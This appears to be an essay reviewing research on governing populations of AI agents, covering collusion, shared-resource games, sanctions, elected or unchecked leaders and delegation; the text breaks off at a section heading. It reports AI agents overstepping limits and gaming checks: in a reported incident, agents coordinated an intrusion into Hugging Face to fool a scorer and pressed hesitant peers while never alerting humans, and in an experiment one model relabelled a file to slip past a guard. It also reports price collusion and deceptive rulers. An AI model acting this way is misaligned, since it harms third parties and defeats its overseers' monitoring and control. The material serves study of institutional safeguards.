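*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (Weingast and Rui de Figueiredo, 2005) describes the two ways a federation can break down. The centre may overpower the members, or the members may free-ride, for example by leaving others to pay for defence. To prevent both, the centre must be strong enough to punish a member that shirks, and the members must be able to unite against a centre that oversteps its powers.

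If each of five members has a strength of 1 and the centre has a strength of 3, the centre can discipline any two members but loses to any four acting together. With a strength of 6 it could overrule all five, and with a strength of 1 it could hardly discipline anyone. A central backstop for AI agents would need the same balance, which would be hard to maintain if the members' strength depended on computing power that one of them could quickly multiply.

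In earlier work on federations that protect markets, Weingast set out more specific conditions. Each level of government needs a defined area of authority, and the lower governments should have the main responsibility for their own economies. The centre must keep trade open between them, and no lower government should be able to count on a bailout. The centre must also be unable to change this division of powers on its own. This last condition matters most, because a centre that could rewrite the division could remove all the other limits. It is also the hardest condition to secure through a written document alone.

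### Written rights and actual rights

Sceptics doubt that a constitution can restrain a majority. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* summarises the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's argument that a bare majority will eventually get power over everything. In his view, requiring a larger majority only means that somebody has to bribe a few more members to switch sides.

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether writing a right into a constitution leads governments to respect it more. They compared constitutions around the world with what governments did, and added case studies and survey experiments. They found little sign of an effect for rights that people mostly exercise as individuals, such as free speech or freedom from torture. They found more evidence of one for rights that people exercise through organisations, such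 as the rights to form trade unions and political parties, and freedom of religion.

Chilton and Versteeg's explanation fits Weingast's model. Someone the police have beaten may have no money for a lawyer and no way to rally others. A trade union already has members, funds and leaders, and its survival depends on the right it is defending, so it has the means and the motive to resist. They think organisations can make repression slower and harder, but cannot always stop a determined government.

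Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effect of a written right from the conditions that produced it. Strong unions may have won both the constitutional clause and the government's respect for it. The findings still count against de Jasay's strongest claim, since some written limits seem to help. They also suggest that a constitution for AI should do more than list individual rights. A right to appeal against an AI system's decision would probably be more useful to people who belong to an association that can inspect the system and pay for the case.

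## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved population

Constitutional economists write rules for people who may be selfish. AI developers can also shape the character of the agents themselves, which might reduce the need for rules. But even agents that are all honest, careful and loyal to their principals can fail as a group in several ways, and better character prevents only some of these failures.

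### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rivals keeping prices high.

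To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated road scenes, the two together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each trained model followed the rule it had learned, and both had the same goal of letting the ambulance through. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect conflict and collusion to become rarer, and more capable agents may make both worse.

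Their evidence on conflict includes GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and repeatedly decided how much to take. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month, or 600 tonnes a year in total. If each tries to take 15 a month, only 25 tonnes remain after the first month. These grow to 50, which the boats take in the second month, emptying the lake after a total catch of 125 tonnes. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. Far stronger models have since replaced all 15, so that figure is out of date.

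The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations. From 2017, many of them adopted software that sets prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. In markets with two stations, adopting the software raised margins by 28%.

### Loyal agents in large groups

Some of the GovSim agents may have been bad at fishing. But skilled agents that are loyal to different principals can still be caught in the contribution game. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well, but if a thousand assistants do it, hardly anyone can find a table.

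Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this problem in groups of up to 256 agents. They asked three inexpensive models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. Each model turned its strategies into code, which played 20 rounds without communication or information about the other players' identities. The games were a contribution game, a game in which the group avoided a disaster if at least half its members contributed, and a game with a shared resource that could run out.

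Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. Users compared earnings and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The table shows the averages after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst total the group could get) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 |
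|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution game | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did worse partly because of how the contribution game works. The pot doubles whatever the group's size, so a player gets back half of each token it contributes in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to be made up entirely of collective-minded users by chance. If half of all users are collective-minded, this happens in 1 in 16 random groups of 4, but almost never in groups of 64. Members of these small groups earn enough that others copy them. Some real shared goods become more valuable as more people use them, so size need not always hurt this much.

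Users gradually switched to selfish instructions because these scored higher. But collective-minded instructions did not guarantee good results either. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 consisting only of Gemini's collective-minded strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare. In the disaster game, collective-minded agents contributed too much. A group of 64 earns 160 a round if exactly 32 players contribute, but only 128 if all of them do. The agents could not talk, so they had no way to decide which 32 should contribute. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave without institutions, and Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need institutions.

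### Prices and conventions that nobody chose

An agent can also harm outsiders by doing exactly what its owner asked. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents built on language models can keep prices high without communicating, as simpler pricing algorithms can. Baronchelli, describing their work, notes that small changes to harmless-looking wording in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose.

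Suppose two sellers each pay 4 for an item and share 100 customers a day. If both charge 10, each makes 300 a day. A seller that cuts its price to 9 takes every customer and makes 500 that day, but if its rival matches the cut the next day, both make 250 a day from then on. The seller that cut first gains 200 once and then loses 50 a day, so the gain is gone after four days of matched prices. Two agents that each want long-run profit, and notice how the other responds, can therefore hold the price at 10 without exchanging a message, leaving no agreement for a regulator to find in their records.

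Groups can also acquire preferences that their members don't appear to have. In a 2025 experiment, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. The agents settled on shared names without central direction. The population sometimes came to strongly prefer one name, although no agent showed that preference when tested individually.

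A small asymmetry in how agents learn could produce this result. For example, agents with no history might choose names A and B equally often, so that a test of any one of them finds no bias. But after a mismatch, an agent that chose B might switch 60% of the time, and one that chose A only 40% of the time. Each mismatch then moves the population slightly towards A on average, and after enough meetings nearly everyone uses it. This is harmless for names, but it would matter if the convention were about which job applicants to call back, because an auditor who examined the agents one at a time would pass them all.

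### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large population of agents went badly wrong at OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

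Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how agents had behaved and worked together. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the agents' main message board to 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for ideas where others could find it. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

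The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. The agents also developed mailboxes and conventions for asking others to hold or veto an action, and they began signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. This organisation often worked poorly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered.

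The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and a wish to help peers or the collective in 21. The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had got its code. The attack therefore could not have improved any agent's score.

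There was little free-riding. Some agents ran experiments to help the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to. This was collusion by Hammond and colleagues' definitions, because the agents had largely overcome the incentive to free-ride in the contribution game, for a purpose that no person wanted.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person for access because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found that these concerns rarely changed what agents did. Agents considered alerting a human in at most six of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and none tried to.

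Human oversight failed as well. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had software that checks the reasoning models write out as they work, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

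*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* opens with this incident and argues that aligning individual models will not be enough. The incident is weak evidence for that claim because these models were not aligned. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messaging had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which suggests that much of the problem can be fixed in the individual agent. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident doesn't show how agents from rival developers would behave when working for owners with opposed interests.

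Working as a group made the agents more dangerous. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues also think the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Tests of single agents would have missed both effects. Central authority over agents also does little good if the people who hold it aren't monitoring them. OpenAI had authority over every agent involved, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance, yet it took well over a week to notice.

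The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Whether better dispositions would be enough

If the trouble is that agents pursue their own ends, developers could build agents that care about everyone's. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, describe such an agent as one that maximises

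its own payoff + λ × (the total payoff of all the agents),

where λ measures how prosocial it is. In the four-player game, contributing a token costs the agent 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent contributes once λ is above 1.

Huang and colleagues argue that rules cannot fully replace this disposition, because no contract covers everything. For example, if two firms' agents agree to build software together, the contract can require each to deliver its part, but a selfish agent will deliver something mediocre if nobody can verify effort. More generally, when a rule has to treat different situations alike and the best action differs between them, the rule will be wrong in some of them. They prove that self-interested agents then lose some welfare under any available rule. The proof assumes that in some of these situations no available rule makes the best outcome a stable choice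 for selfish agents, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. How often real contracts meet the assumption is an empirical question. The result does not hold with complete contracts, or with unlimited payments tied to the right outcome.

The experiment tested the idea on five models in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent also chose high or low effort. The contract could not cover effort. The scores below are averages across the models, and 100 means the group always reached its best outcome.

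| | Told to be selfish | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Contract enforced by code | 39 | 87 | 100 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated about 82% of the time but put in less effort, so their score stayed low. Without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank to 16 points and was no longer statistically significant. Prosocial agents also did better in a version of the GovSim fishery, where the fish stock lasted about four months longer on average.

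These are large effects, but the prosocial agents had been told to maximise the group's total, so the experiment mostly shows that models can follow that instruction. The middle column is more surprising because agents with no instruction either way did almost as well as prosocial ones once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one. People in Ostrom's laboratory experiments also gained a great deal from talk alone.

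Without an agreement, most current models are not prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how each of five models played without instructions. Four had values near zero, while GPT-4o, the oldest, had a value of about 4 or more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, and cites work by Li and Shirado in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Developers could train models to be more prosocial, but *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among agents, cautions that simple methods of doing so may fail under real incentives and as models become more capable.

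Those incentives are the harder problem. Huang and colleagues found that a single defector can make a prosocial group collapse, and that it does especially well when no other agent is exploiting the group. A user who knows this has a reason to choose a selfish agent, as the imitating users did in Willis and colleagues' simulation. Users are then in a contribution game themselves, in which choosing a prosocial agent is the contribution. Developers could remove the choice by training every model to be prosocial, but a developer that sold a more selfish one might attract their customers. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before agreeing to cooperate. This would keep selfish agents out, but it would require an institution to make the inspection trustworthy.

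Good behaviour may spread from one agent to others. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng et al., 2026) found that one aligned agent could get untrained agents to cooperate in a repeated team version of the prisoner's dilemma just by talking to them. This is encouraging for developers whose agents will meet unfamiliar agents. But in July, a message from a peer was enough to make a hesitant agent resume an attack, so openness to persuasion helps only if the agents doing the persuading are well-behaved.

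Prosocial agents would probably remove many conflicts, at least where they can recognise one another. Prosociality would not have helped the two driving models, which already had the same goal. It could also make collusion worse, depending on whose welfare the agents count. Huang and colleagues' formula adds up the payoffs of the agents in the game, which leaves out the customers in the market with two sellers. A seller that cuts its price to 9 gains 200 that day but lowers the sellers' joint profit by 100. A seller with λ above 2 will therefore keep its price at 10, even if it never expects to meet its rival again.

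## Experiments that put AI agents under institutions

Remedies for these group failures include changing what agents care about and changing the rules around them. Since 2025, researchers have tested rules by putting language-model agents into small games, varying who makes the rules and what happens to agents that break them, and counting how often failures occur.

### Fines in a market with two firms

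*Institutional AI* tests rules against collusion in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each round, the agent running each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. One firm makes product A for 40 and B for 50, while the other has the opposite costs. The agents cannot communicate, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes from one round to the next.

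The two firms can still collude by dividing the market. Suppose each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. If both firms compete in both products, each price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the product it makes more cheaply, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, always telling the agents to maximise long-run profit. One regime had no rules against collusion. In another, the prompt included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, enforced regime, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion. A firm that showed such signs got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits, and in the worst cases a suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

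| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Pairs of Grok agents colluded less under it, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more. The threat of enforcement alone was rarely enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 enforced runs and imposed 427 fines.

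The design favours the enforced regime in one respect, because the program punished the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion. Its notices also advised firms to diversify. A firm could avoid fines and appear less collusive by spreading its output, whether or not customers paid less. Firms under the written ban got no such ongoing advice, so the results do not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice.

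### A written rule that worked

Written rules did much better in an experiment on confidential files, the first from the POLIS research programme. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had an agent at one organisation, Alpha, look for a specialist to process a file. Sending the file to a specialist at another organisation, Beta, earned 10 points but broke Alpha's rules unless the agent first got approval, which reduced the score to 9. Using Alpha's own specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the episode. Four inexpensive models each played 96 episodes under each of six regimes.

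| Regime | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The guards were programs that could block an action. All 22 failures of the weaker guard came in episodes where an ordinary edit could change the permission shown on the file. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them. In one typical episode, it relabelled the file, which made the transfer look permitted, and then sent the file to Beta. The stronger guard ignored such edits and accepted only genuine approvals or a clean-up of the file authorised by its owner.

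The detailed rule and the stronger guard had the same score but worked differently. Agents that had read the detailed rule never attempted a violation. Agents under the stronger guard attempted violations in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those they found a permitted way to finish after the guard stopped them. The guard would presumably also stop a new model that ignored written rules. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.8%, or 8,000 leaks in a million files. Wording also had effects that would have been hard to predict. Adding the file's original permission to the prompt raised violations from 0 to 7.

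Several differences might explain why a written rule worked here and not in the market. Alpha's agent gave up only one point in ten by asking for approval, while firms that compete in the market example above give up about a fifth of their profit every round. The market ban was also harder to follow. It forbade firms to divide the market but required them to choose the quantities that would maximise their own profit, and it didn't specify how much specialisation was too much. A firm that makes product A more cheaply has an innocent reason to make more of it, whereas sending a file to Beta without approval is a single act that an agent can easily recognise as a breach.

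The market agents also had many rounds to learn which actions were profitable, while an episode with the file lasted at most six actions. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving the market agents the monitoring program's exact thresholds in writing, with no fines. Abdullah X cautions against ranking prompts above guards in general. The 27 violations under the brief rule suggest that a written rule has to be precise, and that agents also have to be able to obey it without giving up much.

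### Agents that choose whether to have sanctions

In both studies, the designers decided how to enforce the rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) left part of that choice to the agents. Seven copies of a model played a contribution game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine each other and a group without sanctions. Each token spent on a fine took three from its target. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

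People who played an earlier version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93% of them chose the group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B was similar, contributing 18.7 tokens and almost always choosing sanctions. OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens, chose sanctions only 28% of the time and kept at least three quarters of its tokens in 69% of its decisions. o3-mini on its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens, so joining did not guarantee cooperation. Most of the cooperative models hardly ever fined anyone and used the sanctions mainly to reward each other. Their cooperation therefore may not depend on punishment as people's does.

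The link between reasoning and free-riding may not be general, because all the reasoning models in that study came from OpenAI. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, compared 41 open-weight models. Across six games, the reasoning versions were no less cooperative on average, and larger models cooperated more. In one game, the models drew on a shared pool, and they ended up slightly further from the group's best outcome when they could fine each other. Players could fine only members of their own group of five, while a second group drew on the same pool. The fishers in the Gulf of California had a similar problem with poachers they could not exclude.

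### Laws that agents write themselves

Under Ostrom's design principles, the people who live under a rule can help change it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents that power using GovSim-SelfGovern, an extension of the GovSim fishery. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round or it eventually starves. They can propose laws as short programs that limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and previews its effects, and a law that wins a majority vote stays in force in later rounds.

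Eight models each played five runs in every condition. A run succeeded if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. When the lake could regenerate 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35, communities with laws succeeded in 30 of 40 runs (75%), and those without laws in 21 of 40 (52.5%). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. When the lake could regenerate only 32.5 units, just below what the agents needed, 5% of runs succeeded with or without laws.

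In the harshest setting, the yield fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. The community had to live off savings, expel someone or let someone starve. Rehm tried three changes to ordinary voting in this setting.

| Government under fatal scarcity | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 (0%) |
| Majority vote | 1 (2.5%) |
| One agent can enact laws alone (a dictator) | 6 (15.0%) |
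| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 (27.5%) |
| Majority vote, with a reserve of 100 units | 11 (27.5%) |

Agents expelled by their peers did not count as having starved, so the last two rows show equal scores despite very different outcomes. All 11 successful communities with extended reasoning expelled members, while ten of the 11 successful communities with the reserve kept all five agents. With a yield of 28, five agents fall 7 units short each round, or 84 over a whole game. A reserve of 100 can cover that shortfall if the agents pass a law to share it out.

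Ordinary voting failed partly because agents would not vote for expulsion. They often drafted such laws, but across all three settings they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named someone who would have to leave. To find out why, Rehm reran the vote on different versions of one law. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters on the unnamed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had understood what the law would do. When the ballot named the agent who would be removed later, support fell to 33%.

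When the ballot named nobody, agents approved a law that would remove them about as readily as one that would remove another agent. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of behaviour from people, who agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. Procedure also affected the agents' votes. Support for removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, but by only 10 when they were told that the expelled agent would die.

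The dictator succeeded six times and voting once, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that a community in an emergency needs a single ruler. The dictators were not especially active either, enacting 3.3 laws per run, compared with 3.7 under ordinary voting and 10.6 under voting with extended reasoning. Rehm did not test a dictator with extended reasoning or a reserve, so the comparison leaves open whether the single ruler or the lack of extended reasoning held the community back.

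### Bosses, kings and elected leaders

In a simulation called SovSIM, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent power over the resource itself, rather than the power to make laws, which Rehm's dictator had. Four agents share a pool worth $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original $120. When the agents are equal, each can take up to $30 a round. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains.

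Borah tested 11 models, with five runs of each in every condition, and analysed six in more detail. In those six, groups of equals made the pool last all 12 rounds in 90% of runs. That share fell to 47% with a boss, 23% with a king, and 13% with a king who also announced the size of the pool and could lie about it. These kings gave a false size in 94% of rounds, though the pool did not run out significantly faster than under a king who made no announcements.

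Comparing the king with the boss shows that limiting a ruler's power can make the pool last longer. With GPT-5, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average under a king and all 12 under a boss. With Llama-3.3-70B, it lasted 2.0 rounds under a king and 7.8 under a boss. The limit wasn't needed with GPT-4o, whose kings restrained themselves until the last round, though each agent still earned more on average under a boss. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool ran out early either way. These results give designers some reason to limit rulers when they don't know whether those rulers are good, but the game contains no emergency in which a good ruler would need to exceed the limit.

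Nobody had trained these kings to serve the others, and like everyone else they earned more in a round by taking more for themselves. Borah's results therefore show what ordinary models do with unchecked power, but give little evidence of how a successfully aligned sovereign AI would behave.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case because they varied the leader's character. Their agents shared a fishery for up to six rounds. In some groups, four candidates with different characters offered plans, and the other agents elected one candidate as leader each round. Other groups had a fixed leader or none. Leaders could guide the group, but each agent chose its own catch. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups that held elections caught 55% more fish in total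 than groups without leaders, and 17% more than groups with a fixed leader of average quality.

The average conceals a large difference between good and bad fixed leaders. These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty:

| Leader | Total catch | Fishery lasted all six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 90% |
| Elected | 178.6 | 63% |
| None | 118.1 | 0% |
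| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 0% |

A prosocial leader whom nobody could replace did better than elections, and a competitive one did worse than no leader at all. The order stayed the same when prompts allowed lying. On these figures, a group should prefer elections to a fixed leader unless it is at least 65% sure that the leader will be prosocial rather than competitive. It would need to be much surer if a competitive leader could do more damage than emptying a lake.

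This comparison is flawed because the leaders also fished. A group with elections included four candidates, some of them greedy, while a group with a fixed leader included only that one leader character. Part of the gap between groups with elections and groups with the prosocial leader may therefore come from who was fishing rather than how the leader was chosen.

### One centre or several

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) is the most direct test of one centre against many. It begins with a mathematical model in which agents can hand their decisions to a centre, the paper's term for a leader. An agent on its own loses 1 point each round. A group of *m* agents loses 1 point in total, so each member loses 1/*m*, but joining takes another 0.6 from each member for lost control. In a group of two, each member saves only 0.5, so an agent gains by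 joining only if the group will have at least three members.

The centre can gain 0.4 a round by exploiting a member, but the member may then leave. In a group of three, one departure raises the centre's own share of the cost from 0.33 to 0.50. In a group of ten, it raises that share only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the centre loses little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that, with the numbers they chose, the threat of leaving can deter exploitation only in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centres. This is a reason to have many centres even when a single large one would be cheapest to run, provided that members who leave are hard to replace.

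They then ran five pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small recent model. In one simulation of each pair, all the agents started under a single centre, while in the other they started independent. Both simulations then followed the same rules, and any agent could offer to lead a new group. Exploited members had to leave at the next opportunity, though they might later be able to return.

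| | Started under one centre | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the opening period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from cooperation that went to centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the members as a group would have been better off alone. Dispersed power therefore reduced exploitation somewhat, but a great deal remained. Leaving was a weak threat because centres could attract new members or win back old ones. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, broke up and formed again. Given the same situations, GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, started new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly stressed that the centre could replace anyone who left.

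Five pairs are too few to establish the difference between the columns. The single centre was also only a starting point, because it could not stop rivals from forming. A singleton could, so the experiment is better evidence about whether competing leaders treat their members well than about whether one permanent ruler would.

Dispersed decisions can also waste opportunities even when nobody exploits anyone. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four buyers and four sellers under five sets of trading rules, keeping their values and costs the same. The market achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central program collected sealed offers and matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, but only 56.4% when traders bargained in random pairs. The central program resembles a narrow shared service more than a sovereign, because it follows a fixed procedure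 and has no goals for the traders. The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81% of the possible gains in paired bargaining but only 35% in an auction where traders arrived one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33% in bargaining and 81% in the auction. A market open to everyone's agents may therefore have trouble finding rules that suit them all.

### Small games with honest referees

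Rules worked best in these experiments when the designers had defined a breach in advance and software could detect or prevent it, as with the market fines, the stronger file guard and the limit on the boss. They worked worst when agents had to decide among themselves who should bear a loss, or when a leader expected to replace anyone who left.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Borah ran each model only five times per condition, and the differences that Rehm found under fatal scarcity amount to a few runs out of 40. Many of the agents were small or old models. Stronger models may behave differently, and the direction of the change varied across these studies. Extended reasoning helped Rehm's voters, but o1-mini reasoned that it should free-ride, and GPT-6 Sol exploited more than a smaller related model.

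Behaviour in simple games can still help predict behaviour elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues also put their models into teams that analysed scientific data on a shared budget. Models that had made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate reports, even after allowing for general ability. The games therefore predict useful teamwork, but this doesn't show that a rule that prevents harm in a game would prevent it in a real market.

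As in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, the designers also supplied a reliable referee, here software that recorded every move and carried out every penalty. Agents in these games had almost no opportunity to attack the referee, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which aimed to fool their scorer. DeepSeek came closest when it relabelled the confidential file, an ordinary edit that defeated the weaker guard.

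## Whether the conditions behind human self-government hold for AI agents

Ostrom's farmers and fishers could mostly monitor and enforce their own rules, partly because they were settled neighbours who knew the resource, depended on it for life and could hurt one another. AI agents lack most of these conditions by default. Designers can supply some of them, and agents can make commitments that no farmer could.

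### Six conditions

Software disrupts stable membership more than it disrupts any other condition for self-government. The farmers who met near Valencia in 1435 knew who belonged to the group. An operator can start a thousand agents, delete them within hours and bring one back under a new name. A register of the people or firms behind the agents restores some stability. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* describes MoltJournal, which holds operators responsible for their agents and records which model produced each contribution.

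Repeated dealings are easier to arrange. In the four-player game, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of another round reached one half, but only if the players remembered who had cheated. A language model typically starts a task with no memory of earlier ones unless its software provides a record. Designers can make this record far more complete than village gossip, but it deters cheating only if it stays attached to the operator when the operator switches agents.

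Giving AI agents a stake in the future is harder. Farmers who wrecked a shared canal would have nothing to leave to their children, but an agent that exists for one task loses nothing by emptying a lake. Developers could make agents care about their own survival, but such agents would have a reason to resist shutdown. It seems safer to leave the stake with the owner, who can lose a deposit or a contract. This works only to the extent that the agent is loyal to its owner.

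Agents have shared norms of a kind, because developers train them on much of the same text. Their norms can still conflict, as those of the two driving models did over the ambulance. An agent may also know a norm as well as a villager does but lose nothing by breaking it.

AI agents have more local knowledge than people in some ways and less in others. An agent can read every entry in a log, while a farmer in Valencia saw little beyond the neighbour upstream. But the agent doesn't know what nobody wrote down, such as which field floods first. To make rules that suit a place, agents need some way to ask the people who live there.

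AI agents mostly do not have roughly equal power. In two simulated runs of Anthropic's staff market, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with a weaker agent and $65 with a stronger one. Baronchelli also cites work by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants tended to prefer goods and papers that an AI had described, so people without an agent may do worse still. An operator can equalise power within its own system by giving every agent the same model and computing budget, and the simulations with bosses and kings suggest that limits on power can help. But agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

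### Monitors that fail together

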